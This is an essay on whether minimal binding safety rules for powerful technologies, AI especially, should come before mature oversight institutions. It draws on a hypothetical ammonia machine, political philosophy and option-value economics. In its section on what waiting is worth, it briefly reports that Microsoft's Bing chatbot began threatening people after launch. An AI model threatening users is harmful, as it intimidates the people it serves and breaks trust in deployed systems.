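# Safety rules first, oversight institutions later: the order in which powerful technologies should be regulated

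## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

Governments control dangerous technologies with rules and institutions. A rule requires a maker or operator to do something, such as fit a relief valve, keep a reactor below a certain power or report an accident within three days. An institution writes such rules, checks whether makers and operators follow them, and changes them when they turn out to be wrong. Governments now use both for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power.

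Safety rules can be made much faster than oversight institutions. A willing legislature can pass a short statute in months, and SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models, took effect about three months after it was signed. A competent regulator takes years to build, because it has to hire people who understand the technology, obtain legal powers, and see enough accidents to learn from them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible institutions for AI, domestic regulation of nuclear power developed piece by piece over seventy years.

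In between, the technology spreads. Writers on technology law call this the pacing problem. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) credits the author Larry Downes with the best statement of it: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". His statement is more a slogan than a measurement, and it groups statutes with agencies, although a statute can move much faster. Statutes can also stall. As of mid-October 2026, the US Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If statutes can take effect before agencies are ready, somebody has to decide whether they should.

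One answer, the floor-first order, is that a few minimal safety rules should be binding before a powerful technology is widely used, while the institutions that oversee it mature over the following years. Whether this order is right depends a good deal on what its terms mean.

### Floor, institution, deployment

A safety floor is a small set of binding minimum requirements that every developer or operator must meet, whatever else the law later adds. Voluntary pledges, however sincere, do not qualify because they are not binding. In September 2026, for example, President Donald Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The requirements must apply to everyone because a single careless operator can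 do the harm that careful ones avoid.

The word "floor" has a second use in American politics. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups ask for mandatory government standards for AI, which would be a safety floor. They also ask for a federal "floor" that states may exceed. This second use is about which legislatures may add to the rules. A country with only one legislature could have a safety floor without facing that question.

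A floor can contain both permanent rules and interim rules, which lawmakers adopt to hold until a fuller regime replaces them. A duty to report fatal accidents might be permanent. A crude size limit, adopted because nobody yet knows the safe size, is an interim rule and should end once the safe size is known.

A mature oversight institution sets standards, licenses makers or operators, inspects them, investigates accidents, gives those it rules against a way to appeal, and revises its own rules in the light of what it finds. It has the expertise, staff, legal powers, independence and accountability to do all of this. The US road safety agency does several of these jobs. According to the Associated Press, it crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, analyses the data, shares them with the public and prescribes national standards. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, from the International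 Center for Future Generations, notes that inspectors in civil nuclear power come at the start and return repeatedly.

An office with a relevant name is not necessarily a mature oversight institution. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a policy can state a strong objective without making any institution responsible for carrying it out, so capacity begins with a clear mandate and suitable authority. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates advanced AI models, shows that an existing office can be far from mature. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its safety research and had $10 million a year to spend, the Associated Press found. Its British counterpart has about £66 million a year,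 according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

Widespread deployment is the release of a technology to so many users or sites that recalling it is slow, costly or impossible. Other stages usually come before it. During development, a firm builds and tests the technology on its own premises. During internal use, the firm also puts it to work there. In a limited release, the firm gives it to a few known users whose access it can withdraw.

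The number of users matters only as a rough guide to how hard a technology is to recall. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off its customers quickly, though this disrupts those who have built their work around the model. CNA reports that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, can never get the copies back, even if only a few thousand people downloaded them.

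Some dangers also arise before any release. The International Center for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* describes how a laboratory might build a dangerous model, by accident or deliberately for safety research, decide not to release it, and then have it stolen. A safety floor that applied only at the point of sale would not cover this case. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, sets separate requirements for training and deployment in its tiered proposal for AI, though the lowest tier with any requirements has none for training. A safety floor should therefore bind before widespread deployment at the latest, and earlier for some technologies.

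### Four possible orders

Suppose a firm invents a machine the size of a garden shed that makes ammonia, the raw material of most nitrogen fertiliser, from air, water and electricity. Farmers want it badly, so the firm sells 500 machines at launch and the number in use doubles every six months. Ammonia gas kills people who breathe enough of it, and nobody knows that a seal on the machine's storage tank perishes after three years. Parliament can pass a short act in six months, but building a regulator that understands the machine well would take five years.

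| Order | First rules bind | Machines in use by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Floor first | Month 6 | 1,000 |
| Both together | Month 30 | 16,000 |
| Deployment first, correction afterwards | Month 42 | 64,000 |
| Institution first, with sales allowed meanwhile | Month 60 | 512,000 |

Under the floor-first order, parliament passes an act with four rules: a maximum tank size, an automatic shut-off valve, a minimum distance of 300 metres from any home, and a register of every site. Existing bodies such as fire brigades and courts enforce it. None of the rules covers the seal. When the first seals fail in year three, the tanks are small, the gas mostly drifts over empty fields, and the firm can telephone every owner.

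The risk is that the rules are wrong and stay wrong. Perhaps 100 metres would have been enough, and the act has shut out smallholders who live beside their fields. Or perhaps the machine also gives off a dust that scars its operators' lungs. The act does not address the dust, and parliament may believe it has already dealt with the machine.

If the institution comes first, parliament founds an agency and leaves all the rules to it. The agency writes better rules than parliament could have, and they specifically cover the seal. But it doesn't issue them until year five, when the seals in the 8,000 machines from the first two years have already perished and another 504,000 machines contain the same part. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a US federal framework, follows this order for one of its rules. It would require a government evaluation of advanced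 models before release, but only "once CAISI has sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity".

Parliament could instead forbid sales until the agency is ready. Nobody would then die of gas, but farmers would go five years without cheap fertiliser, which in a country short of food would also cause deaths. The ban would itself be a binding rule that comes before the regulator, so the safe version of the institution-first order includes a very strict interim floor.

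Doing both together means that the rules and the agency start on the same day. This is appealing because no rule ever lacks somebody to apply it. But the rules, which are quicker to prepare, must wait for the agency, here until month 30, when a skeleton agency opens and must license, inspect and investigate all at once. Khan (2026) sees this danger in the plans for CAISI in OpenAI's blueprint, which she reviews provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan thinks that building several first-of-their-kind capabilities at the same time is a common way for new agencies to underdeliver.

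The case for deploying first and correcting afterwards is stronger than it may seem. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* gives two reasons why regulators often wait. A new technology may fizzle out and waste their effort, and premature rules may regulate too much or too little because nobody yet has the information to frame them. In the ammonia example, the correction comes six months after the first seals fail, and replacing the seal is a cheap and exact fix. If the leak only smelled bad, this would be the best of the four orders. But people living near the oldest machines have died, and the firm has to find 64,000 machines without a register. The institution-first order could easily become this one if the first deaths forced parliament to act before its agency was ready.

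The example favours the floor because chemists already know that ammonia is poisonous, and a distance rule helps against a leak from any cause. With a technology whose dangers are more obscure, parliament might not have known what to put in the act.

### The argument in four premises

The case for the floor-first order can be set out as follows.

1. Protection from mass harm is a condition of enjoying other goods, liberty included.
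2. The harm may come before a mature institution exists.
3. Lawmakers can write a useful floor, and existing bodies can enforce it, without such an institution.
4. The floor does not stop the institution from maturing.

Therefore the floor should bind before widespread deployment, and the institution can mature afterwards.

The argument needs all four premises, and a reader may well accept some and reject others. If the first is false, safety has no special claim to come early and should be weighed equally with benefits such as cheap fertiliser. If the second is false, parliament loses nothing by waiting for its agency. Someone who rejects only the third faces a harder choice between holding the technology back until a regulator exists and letting it spread unregulated. If the fourth is false, the floor saves lives in the early years but worsens oversight for decades, which might or might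 not be worth it.

The first premise draws most on the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. In HuffPost's *An Excerpt from Security*, he defines basic security as the conditions under which most people, most of the time, can go about their lives without acute fear of death or injury. He holds that all other rights depend on basic security, but not the reverse. Etzioni was writing about foreign policy towards failing and hostile states, so applying his idea to technology needs its own defence. He also warns that trying to remove every threat leads towards a police state.

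The floor is limited in a similar way, because the premise supports rules against mass harm but not a rule against shoddy workmanship. The threshold for "mass" harm is partly a matter of choice. According to CNA, a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to US lawmakers sets it at $1 billion in damage or 50 people dead or seriously injured.

In the second premise, "may" has to mean that the harm is likely enough to come before the institution, and grave enough or hard enough to undo, to make waiting a bad bet. The mere possibility would justify nothing, because almost any harm may come before almost any institution. In the ammonia example, the seal fails in year three and the regulator matures in year five; if those years were swapped, the premise would be false. For AI, oversight currently looks slow to mature. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents (systems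 that carry out many-step tasks by themselves), told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely they act in the real world, even when the task is to book a flight.

The third premise requires that lawmakers know enough to write the rule and that somebody can tell whether a firm is obeying it. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management* offers a way round the lack of knowledge, borrowed from biosafety, where the strictest standards apply if nobody knows how lethal or transmissible a virus is. This approach treats ignorance as a reason for a stricter rule, whereas the actuaries treat it as a reason to wait.

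Khan's evidence is less encouraging. The United States enacted a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later it still had not settled which incidents firms must report, so the duty did not yet bind anyone. She finds exceptions, such as whistleblower protection, where Congress could copy older statutes. The third premise is therefore probably true of some rules and false of others. If so, the content of the floor matters as much as its date.

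The fourth premise has a parallel in Etzioni's *Security First*, which accepts that a newly liberated country may have to work with illiberal local groups, as long as its leaders keep basic security and do not preclude gradual democratisation. The second condition is hard to guarantee, and safety floors have the same difficulty. Legislators who have passed one may lose interest in the subject, and firms that have adapted to the first rules may fight any change to them. The new regulator may also come to serve the firms it regulates, which is known as regulatory capture. But a floor can also give the later institution much of what it needs to start work. Inspectors who arrive in year five will want to know where the ammonia machines are and which of them have leaked, and those records will exist only if an early rule required them.

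## Does order come before liberty?

The first premise is that protection from mass harm is a condition of enjoying other goods, including liberty. Philosophers have debated similar claims for centuries, though they were thinking of bandits, armies and kings rather than machines. They often express the idea by saying that order, or security, comes "first".

Security can come before liberty in at least three senses. It may have more *moral weight*, so that a government able to provide only one should provide security. Liberty may *depend causally* on security, so that people cannot enjoy it for long unless they are safe. Or security may come first *in time*, with the government establishing it now and turning to liberty later. The floor-first order is a claim about time, while most of the philosophical arguments that seem to support it are about weight or dependence.

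Suppose a mine has forty tunnels, and the roofs of six are close to falling. The managers don't know which six. The miners do, but the company dismisses anyone who complains. If the legislature protected complaints first, the miners would name the six tunnels within a week, and the company, which can prop one tunnel a month, could prop them all in six months. A legislature might instead deal with the roofs first, because a miner's life matters more than his freedom to complain and he has to be alive to complain. The company would then prop the tunnels in the order of its map, and might not reach the last bad roof for more than three years.

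Here the freedom to complain should come earlier because a legislature can grant it quickly and complaints help to make the roofs safe. This is so even though the freedom ranks below life and depends on it. Rank and dependence are not enough to set a timetable, so the legislature also needs to know how long each measure takes, when the danger will arrive, and whether one measure helps with the other. In the argument for the floor-first order, much of this information has to come from the second premise, that the harm may arrive before the institution. The first premise can show at most that protection from mass harm deserves a high rank.

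### The case for putting order first

The classic argument comes from Thomas Hobbes. Writing in 1651, just after the English civil wars, Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, asks how people would live without "a common power to keep them all in awe". His answer runs as follows:

1. People are roughly equal in ability. Even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining with others.
2. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies.
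3. Each then has reason to fear the other, and the safest course is to strike first. This is true even of someone who would happily have stayed within modest bounds, because his neighbours may not.
4. The result is a state of war. Hobbes means by this a known readiness to fight, which may last for years with little actual fighting, much as bad weather is more than a shower or two.
5. In such a state nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds. There is no justice either, since there is no law.

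Hobbes argues that industry, learning and justice all depend on a common power, and that without one life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". He doesn't claim that the whole world was ever in this condition. His best evidence is that even sceptics lock their doors at night, and lock their chests against their own servants, when there are already laws and armed officers to protect them.

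Hobbes's solution is for each person to give up the right to do whatever he likes, provided that others do so too, and to accept only as much liberty against them as he would allow them against himself. Anyone who gave up the right alone would make himself prey. This condition helps explain why a safety floor has to bind every developer. A firm that fits an expensive valve when its rivals do not may lose customers to them.

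The rest of the argument carries over to technology less easily. A country with police and courts already has its common power, and a firm that sells a leaky ammonia machine does not return it to a state of war. The closest parallel is with Hobbes's first step, because a technology that lets one angry person kill thousands would make the weakest far more dangerous to everyone else, and the existing police might not be able to cope. Hobbes's argument therefore strongly supports a floor for technologies of that kind, but offers very little support for one for most others.

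In *The Federalist 51*, one of a series of newspaper essays defending the proposed US Constitution, James Madison (1788) writes that those who frame a government must first enable it to control the governed, and "in the next place, oblige it to controul itself". His "first" gives the order in which a designer should think about the two tasks, although the sentence read alone might justify a strong state now and a limited one later. Madison spends most of the essay on how government controls itself, through elections, a divided legislature, a division of power between the states and the federal government, and officials with both the means and the motive to resist each other. He was defending a single document that would do both tasks at once, so a constitution that created an army immediately and left the courts for thirty years would not have met his requirement.

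The American political scientist Samuel Huntington quotes the same sentence and does treat it as a timetable. His *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) is about the new and poor states of Asia, Africa and Latin America. In the two decades after the Second World War, 17 of the 20 Latin American countries had successful coups, and the number of prolonged insurgencies around the world rose from 28 in 1958 to 42 in 1965. Huntington argues that this turmoil arose because cities, schools and newspapers drew new groups into politics faster than parties, courts and civil services could develop to deal with their demands. He writes that people may have order without liberty but cannot have liberty without order, and that "Authority has to exist before it can be limited".

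The last claim is true, but it isn't enough to support Huntington's timetable. Nobody can limit an authority that does not exist, but a constitution can limit one from its first day, as Madison's did. For the timetable, Huntington also relies on the causal claim that early elections in a country without political organisations strengthen disruptive groups and destroy what public authority exists. Whether countries that put order first did better is a question for historians of state-building.

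Huntington's work also gives the floor-first order only partial support. His diagnosis, that institutions lag behind social and economic change, is close to the pacing problem, but his remedy is to build the institutions. In a foreword to the 2006 edition of Huntington's book, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama describes the strategy that grew out of this remedy, in which a modernising dictatorship provides order and a rule of law, and democracy and civic participation come afterwards. Applied to technology, this would mean holding back the ammonia machine until the regulator is ready, which is the institution-first order with a ban on sales. A defender of the floor could reply that Huntington was writing about countries whose governments could not govern. Where fire brigades and courts already work, a legislature can have a few rules enforced without waiting for a new agency.

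Huntington counted the Soviet Union, along with the United States and Britain, among the states with effective governments. Fukuyama's foreword compares Soviet strength to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with little behind it, because the people living under the system, including many at the top of the Communist Party, did not believe it was legitimate. An order may look solid for decades and still lack the legitimacy it needs.

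The British philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, calls securing "order, protection, safety, trust, and the conditions of cooperation" the first political question, because people have to solve it before they can solve, or even raise, any other. He argues that a state has to keep answering this question as circumstances change, while it deals with everything else, so he does not mean that it is a first stage to be finished before the others begin.

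Williams then adds that a state must give each subject an acceptable reason for its authority, a requirement he calls the basic legitimation demand. A state is meant to save people from terror, so one that terrorises them has become part of the problem. When a state coerces people and also tells them they would be wrong to fight back, it is claiming authority over them and owes them a reason. Its strength cannot be that reason, because a bandit has strength too. People's acceptance of the state's justification doesn't count either if they accept it only because the state has drilled them into doing so.

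Williams gives the example of the helots of ancient Sparta. The Spartans enslaved them and openly treated them as enemies, and in at least one period Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the helots when they took office. In his view, Sparta was therefore at war with the helots rather than governing them. If a state calls people its subjects but leaves them with virtually no protection, it can't explain to them why they shouldn't revolt.

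Williams wanted to base this demand on politics itself instead of on a moral theory, but the political theorist Matt Sleat objects that a duty to justify power to every subject only makes sense if one already believes that all persons matter. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the Basic Legitimation Demand*, replies that a state must justify its power only to the people whose allegiance it claims, and that Sparta never claimed the helots' allegiance. This reply keeps Williams consistent, but it means the demand does not protect people whom a state openly treats as enemies, or people across a border who breathe gas from its machines. Williams himself says that slavery like the helots' surely violates rights, but that explaining why would take a longer account.

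Williams's remark about free speech may be the most useful part of his view here. He says liberals protect it primarily because citizens and others need to know whether the state is meeting the legitimation demand. People who cannot speak cannot easily tell one another that the state has failed to protect them. This liberty therefore helps keep order acceptable, as the freedom to complain did in the mine.

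### Etzioni's primacy of life

Amitai Etzioni, the main source for the first premise, makes all three kinds of claim in *A Right Above All Others*, a short essay based on his book *Security First* (2007). He argues for dependence by pointing out that the dead cannot exercise their rights. He argues for weight by pointing to criminal law, where free societies punish murder, maiming and torture much more severely than theft or discrimination. He concludes that when a government or an occupying power cannot advance all rights at once, protecting life "must come first".

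The criminal codes show that people value life very highly, but not that a society should finish protecting life before it protects anything else. No society behaves that way; police forces, for example, investigate burglaries while murders remain unsolved.

Etzioni also has evidence that security supports liberty. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, nearly 70 per cent of Americans were strongly inclined to give up various constitutional rights to prevent more attacks. By 2005, after several years without another attack on American soil, about 70 per cent were more concerned with protecting civil rights than with increasing security. In the longer version that HuffPost printed, he concedes that the polls are not fully comparable. They also measure what people told pollsters rather than what happened to their rights. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it supports one of the better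 arguments for the floor-first order. Etzioni expects that if terrorists destroyed an American city with a nuclear weapon, the government would suspend rights widely. If a technological disaster had a similar effect, a modest rule beforehand could spare a country much harsher rules afterwards.

Besides warning about the police state, he says the principle does not justify curtailing freedoms for marginal gains in places such as London, Madrid or New York, where people already have basic security. According to HuffPost's excerpt, free countries may sometimes need additional powers, but only with compelling evidence that the powers are necessary and close monitoring of the people who use them.

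Jonathan Rauch's sympathetic review of the book in Reason, *Export Security, Not Democracy*, shows how little a government must do to meet Etzioni's standard of basic security. A regime could qualify without independent courts or elections, provided that it protected its people from genocide and ethnic cleansing and did not threaten other countries with invasion, terrorism or nuclear weapons. The United States would then promise not to overthrow the regime. The standard makes sense for deciding which governments to leave alone, but citizens would want much more from their own government.

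His definition of basic security also creates a difficulty for the first premise, because it concerns most people, most of the time. In a country as large as the United States, an accident that killed fifty people would be terrible, but it would leave basic security in this sense intact. Yet Anthropic's draft bill would count it as mass harm. A floor aimed at accidents of that size has to be justified by the moral weight of the lives themselves. The argument from dependence applies only to a much larger disaster, or a steady run of smaller ones, because only those would threaten the enjoyment of everyone's other rights.

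### What the friends of liberty reply

In *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), John Locke objects that people who want safety above all may entrust it to somebody more dangerous than their neighbours. He points out that the subjects of an absolute monarch have laws and judges to settle disputes among themselves, but nobody to appeal to against the monarch, so they are still in the state of nature with respect to him. They are worse off than before, because he has an army and denies them the right to defend themselves. Locke mocks the idea that people would take care to avoid harm from polecats or foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions".

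Hobbes answers this kind of complaint later in *Leviathan*, where he says that the worst a government is likely to do to its people hardly compares with the miseries of a civil war. This is hard to believe as a general rule, since several twentieth-century governments killed their own subjects by the million. Hobbes also assumes that the only choice is between an absolute ruler and none. Locke wanted a common judge too, but one who applied "settled standing rules" that were the same for everybody, including the ruler.

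Locke's test distinguishes fairly clearly between two kinds of safety law. A statute that sets a maximum tank size, applies it to every firm and lets a firm challenge an inspector in court does not create the unchecked power Locke warned about. A statute that lets a minister stop the sale of any machine he considers unsafe, without giving reasons or facing an appeal, comes closer to creating it. Both might prevent the same accidents, and a government in a hurry may prefer the second because it is quicker to draft. By Locke's argument, its citizens should still prefer the first.

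The American philosopher Henry Shue's argument conflicts with at least half of Etzioni's claim about dependence. In *Basic Rights* (1980) he argues, much as Etzioni later does, that if people have a right to anything, they also have a right to whatever they need to enjoy it as a right. Nobody can enjoy a right securely if others are free to beat or kill her when she tries to use it, so security is a basic right. Shue thinks the same reasoning covers subsistence, meaning enough food, clothing and shelter, since hunger can stop a person from using her rights as surely as violence can.

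Shue uses "as a right" to mean that a person has both the good itself and society's guarantee of it against the usual threats. Suppose a kindly dictator keeps the streets safe. His subjects are safe only as long as he chooses to protect them, and if he changes his mind they cannot make him resume. To enjoy safety as a right they need some means of demanding it, so Shue counts the liberty to participate in politics and some freedom of movement as basic too. Etzioni holds that other rights depend on security and that security depends on none of them. If Shue is correct, security as a right also depends on some liberties, so no government can provide it first and all the liberties later.

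His critics question whether the links are as tight as he says. *Wrong about Rights*, a review of his book in Reason, criticizes Shue for being certain that participation is necessary, "Whatever such participation amounts to". Others deny that security is strictly necessary for every other right. *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* (Yonehara, 2021) discusses a counterexample from the philosopher Thomas Pogge. Other cases point the same way. A woman in a violent district, whom the police do nothing to protect, may still vote by post and have officials count her vote fairly. She enjoys one right without security, though she may not be confident that she will still enjoy it next year.

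Cases like hers show that the word "condition" in the first premise is too strong. People usually need security to enjoy other rights reliably, but they can sometimes enjoy those rights without it. This weaker claim is enough to justify a floor, but it must also apply to Shue's liberties, which people usually need for reliable security. Someone living beside an ammonia machine may have a safety rule on paper, but unless she can find out where the machines are, complain about a leak and take the owner to court, her protection depends on the goodwill of whoever enforces the rule.

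The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron returned to Shue's argument after 2001 because governments had begun to use something like it. *Security As A Basic Right* calls their version the 9/11 argument. When critics object that a new security measure violates human rights, its defenders answer that people need security to enjoy any rights, so they must give up some rights to have any. Waldron notes that people sometimes make this argument disingenuously. A sound argument about what all rights depend on can be misused to defend any measure labeled "security".

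Waldron's best-known worry is that some people lose their liberty for the sake of other people's security. In an earlier article, *Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance* (2003), he observes that politicians talk of balancing the two as if each citizen gave up a little liberty for more security, when often the liberty and the security belong to different people. If a government detains a thousand members of an unpopular minority without trial and thereby makes sixty million others very slightly safer, the sixty million have given up nothing in exchange. Madison saw a version of this danger, and wrote that a republic has to guard one part of society against the injustice of the other part as well as guarding everyone against the rulers. *Render unto caesar that which is caesar's* (2008) makes a similar criticism of Etzioni's foreign policy, arguing that it abandons poorer minorities and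 powerless dissidents to their fate. The article proposes instead to divide the work, so that charities, social movements and individuals can pursue the moral aims that states neglect.

A defender of order can answer that not every security measure has this pattern. Everyone who boards an aeroplane, for example, goes through the same scanner and gets the same protection. Hobbes's own condition was that a person should claim only as much liberty as he would allow others. That is a reasonable test here, and the thousand detentions fail it. By the same test, a measure can be unfair even when it saves more lives than it takes.

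The political philosopher John Rawls disagrees with the first premise less than he seems to. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he gives a set of basic liberties priority over economic gains and lets a society restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty. A government could not, for instance, take away freedom of speech to make everyone richer. But his basic liberties include freedom of the person, which he says in the revised edition includes freedom from physical assault. When protection from violence clashes with some other liberty, there are therefore liberties at stake on both sides. Rawls also allows the state to limit even freedom of conscience when it can reasonably expect, on evidence that everyone can accept, that public order would otherwise be damaged.

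He also says the priority holds fully only in reasonably favourable circumstances, where a society has the means to make the liberties effective. A society without them may accept less liberty for a time, if this is necessary to reach a state in which everyone can enjoy all the liberties. He adds in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that a principle about meeting citizens' basic needs might come before the basic liberties.

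Of these writers, Rawls comes closest to saying when liberty may legitimately come later. The exception is easy to abuse, because a government can always say that conditions are not yet favourable. Rawls answers that the restriction must be necessary to bring about better conditions, so a ruler who keeps the same restrictions year after year without getting any closer to those conditions can no longer use them as an excuse. Williams suspected that Rawls still took too much for granted. Rawls wanted citizens to support a free society out of a sense of fairness and looked down on "a mere modus vivendi", a truce between groups that would rather not fight. Williams remarks that experience suggests people who have even that much are already lucky.

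### Limits on products and limits on people

All of these writers were thinking about a state's power over its citizens, but a safety floor mostly restricts what firms may build and sell. The first question is therefore whose liberty it takes away. With the ammonia machine, three groups each lose something different.

Developers lose some freedom to make and sell what they like. Rawls says that the freedom to own productive property and the wide freedom of contract favored by defenders of laissez-faire are not basic liberties, so they do not get the special protection he gives to speech and conscience. The rules may still be unfair to small developers. A test that costs $1 million is a nuisance to a large manufacturer but may put a small one out of business, and a rule drafted with the large manufacturer's help may have been designed to do that.

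Users lose access, or get it later and at a higher price. A farmer may reasonably accept the risk from the gas for herself, but her neighbours have not consented to it. Waldron asks who bears the burden. The distance rule protects everyone nearby, but most of the burden falls on the smallholders it shuts out, and if the distance is longer than necessary, part of that burden comes from other people's unnecessary caution. Williams would add that the government owes the smallholders a reason, and that uncertainty about the safe distance is acceptable as a reason only while the uncertainty lasts.

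Researchers have the strongest claim, because their work is closer to thought and speech. A rule about tank size barely affects a university chemist, but a rule against publishing the machine's design, or against buying a machine and cutting it open, would affect her a great deal. She might have found the perishing seal before it killed anyone. If the floor silences her, the legislature loses one of the few people able to say what the floor is missing, and it has made the same mistake as in the mine.

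Even with those costs, limiting a product is usually easier to justify than limiting a citizen. Presuming a person dangerous until he proves otherwise is a grave wrong, but a machine has no interests of its own, so nothing is wrong with presuming it dangerous until somebody has tested it. If the government wrongly delays a firm's launch for a year, it can repay the money the firm lost, but it cannot give a prisoner back his year. A firm can also make something else, while a citizen cannot easily stop being subject to the state. And power over valves and tanks is of little use against political opponents. A government may punish an unfriendly company by withholding its licence, but Locke's standing rules and a right of appeal make this harder.

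These differences are smaller when the product is a means of expression. In 1662 the English Parliament passed a licensing act that limited the number of master printers and required a licence for books. The act was written partly as a regulation of a trade and its equipment, but in effect it controlled what people could read. Locke was among those who argued against renewing it before it lapsed in 1695.

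Rules for AI models fall on both sides of this line. A requirement to guard a model's weights against theft is much like a requirement for a stronger tank, and it takes nothing from the people who use the model. A ban on publishing weights restricts outside researchers, who may need them to look for faults, as well as the criminals it is meant to stop. A floor that required every developer to record what users type and report anything suspicious to the police would formally bind only companies, but it would put citizens' private conversations under surveillance. Locke's and Waldron's objections would apply to it in full.

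## Can safety wait until the institutions are ready?

The second premise is that serious harm may well arrive before a mature institution does, which makes waiting unwise. This isn't true of every technology. If a new lawnmower has a weak guard, it will injure some people in its first summer, the maker will recall it, and the next model will have a better guard. A government could take ten years to set up a lawnmower regulator and lose little by it. But governments often have to decide before they know whether a technology's harms will be this limited and easy to correct.

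### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to control early, when few people own it and its makers can still change the design, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow", in the words that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes much of the later difficulty to politics, because by then the technology has owners, workers and customers who want to keep it.

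Setting safety rules first requires lawmakers to act when they know least about a technology. This is less of a problem when the danger is familiar, as it can be even with a new machine like the ammonia machine. The law review article finds that governments have managed risks best when they already understood how the harm occurred, when they could build caution into equipment and routines, or when the danger came from research rather than from products in use. They have done worse with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define.

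Advanced AI fits the last description well, but some of its dangers are familiar. Security firms understand computer break-ins and epidemiologists understand pathogens, whether a person or an AI creates them. Lawmakers can probably know enough to act early on these two dangers, but they can know much less about others, such as what happens to a democracy whose citizens get their news from chatbots.

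According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge put his hopes in decisions that people could correct easily, rather than in better forecasts. He also recommended keeping several technical options open so that a society never relies on only one. This suggests that early rules can be useful before anyone knows what the harm will be. A register of ammonia machines, for example, makes later control easier whether the seals or the dust turn out to be the problem. His advice applies to the rules too, which should be easy to repeal if they prove bad.

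### What waiting is worth

Economists have analyzed the same choice more exactly. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) describes a piece of land that someone might develop, where the development is permanent and its consequences are uncertain. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) sets out a simple two-period version that works for a technology as well as for land.

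In a hypothetical case, a country can release a technology now or in three years. Releasing it now brings a gain of 10 over those three years. After that, the technology brings either a gain of 100, with 80 per cent probability, or a loss of 200, with 20 per cent probability. Nobody can withdraw it once it is released. Researchers will know by year three which outcome to expect.

- Releasing now is worth 10 + 80 − 40 = 50 on average.
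- Waiting is worth 80, because the country releases the technology only if the news is good.
- Waiting without learning anything would be worth 80 − 40 = 40.

A government that ignored the coming news would compare 50 with 40 and release the technology now. The news adds 40 to the value of waiting, which reverses the decision. Arrow and Fisher call this addition the quasi-option value. In this model, waiting is better whenever the benefit lost in the meantime (here 10) is smaller than the loss multiplied by its probability (here 40). If the benefit from the first three years were 50 instead, the country should go ahead at once, even though the step is irreversible.

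The result depends on the country learning whether the technology is dangerous even if nobody uses it. If only release can reveal the danger, waiting is worth 40 again and the country should release. Fisher and Hanemann accept this, but they ask how much use is needed to reveal the danger. If a trial on a hundred farms would expose the bad seal, the country can get nearly all of the 80 without selling half a million machines.

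Safety researchers can learn more from a slowdown in AI development now than they could have a few years ago. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But laboratory work can't reveal every fault. The Centre for Future Generations points out in *Why we should regulate AI before development* that some faults appear only in use, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening people after its launch.

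Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model. A firm can scale a technology up but not back down, and it either ignores some of the harm to others or takes more than its share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns about the danger. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as information comes in. A firm that goes slower than the cap keeps the option of stopping, which benefits society as well as the firm. They also prove that, of all the policies with this guarantee, the adjustable cap is the only one the regulator will still want to carry out later.

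Parliament could write a crude cap into its ammonia act, for example by allowing no more than 2,000 machines until the oldest had run for four years. A cap that changes with the evidence is harder, because somebody has to assess the evidence and adjust the cap, and for that the country needs at least the beginnings of a regulator.

Option value can also count against early rules. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, notes that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility, which "work in opposite directions". Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act now, but a power station can't recover the money it spends on scrubbers if the pollutant proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. In his basic model, the social cost of a pollutant drifts unpredictably and the cost of the policy is wholly sunk. The government should then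 act only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost by a factor of γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. If γ falls from 3 to 1.5, the required benefit rises from one and a half times the cost to three times. The economist Charles Sims writes that the irreversible cost of a policy often matters more than the irreversible damage.

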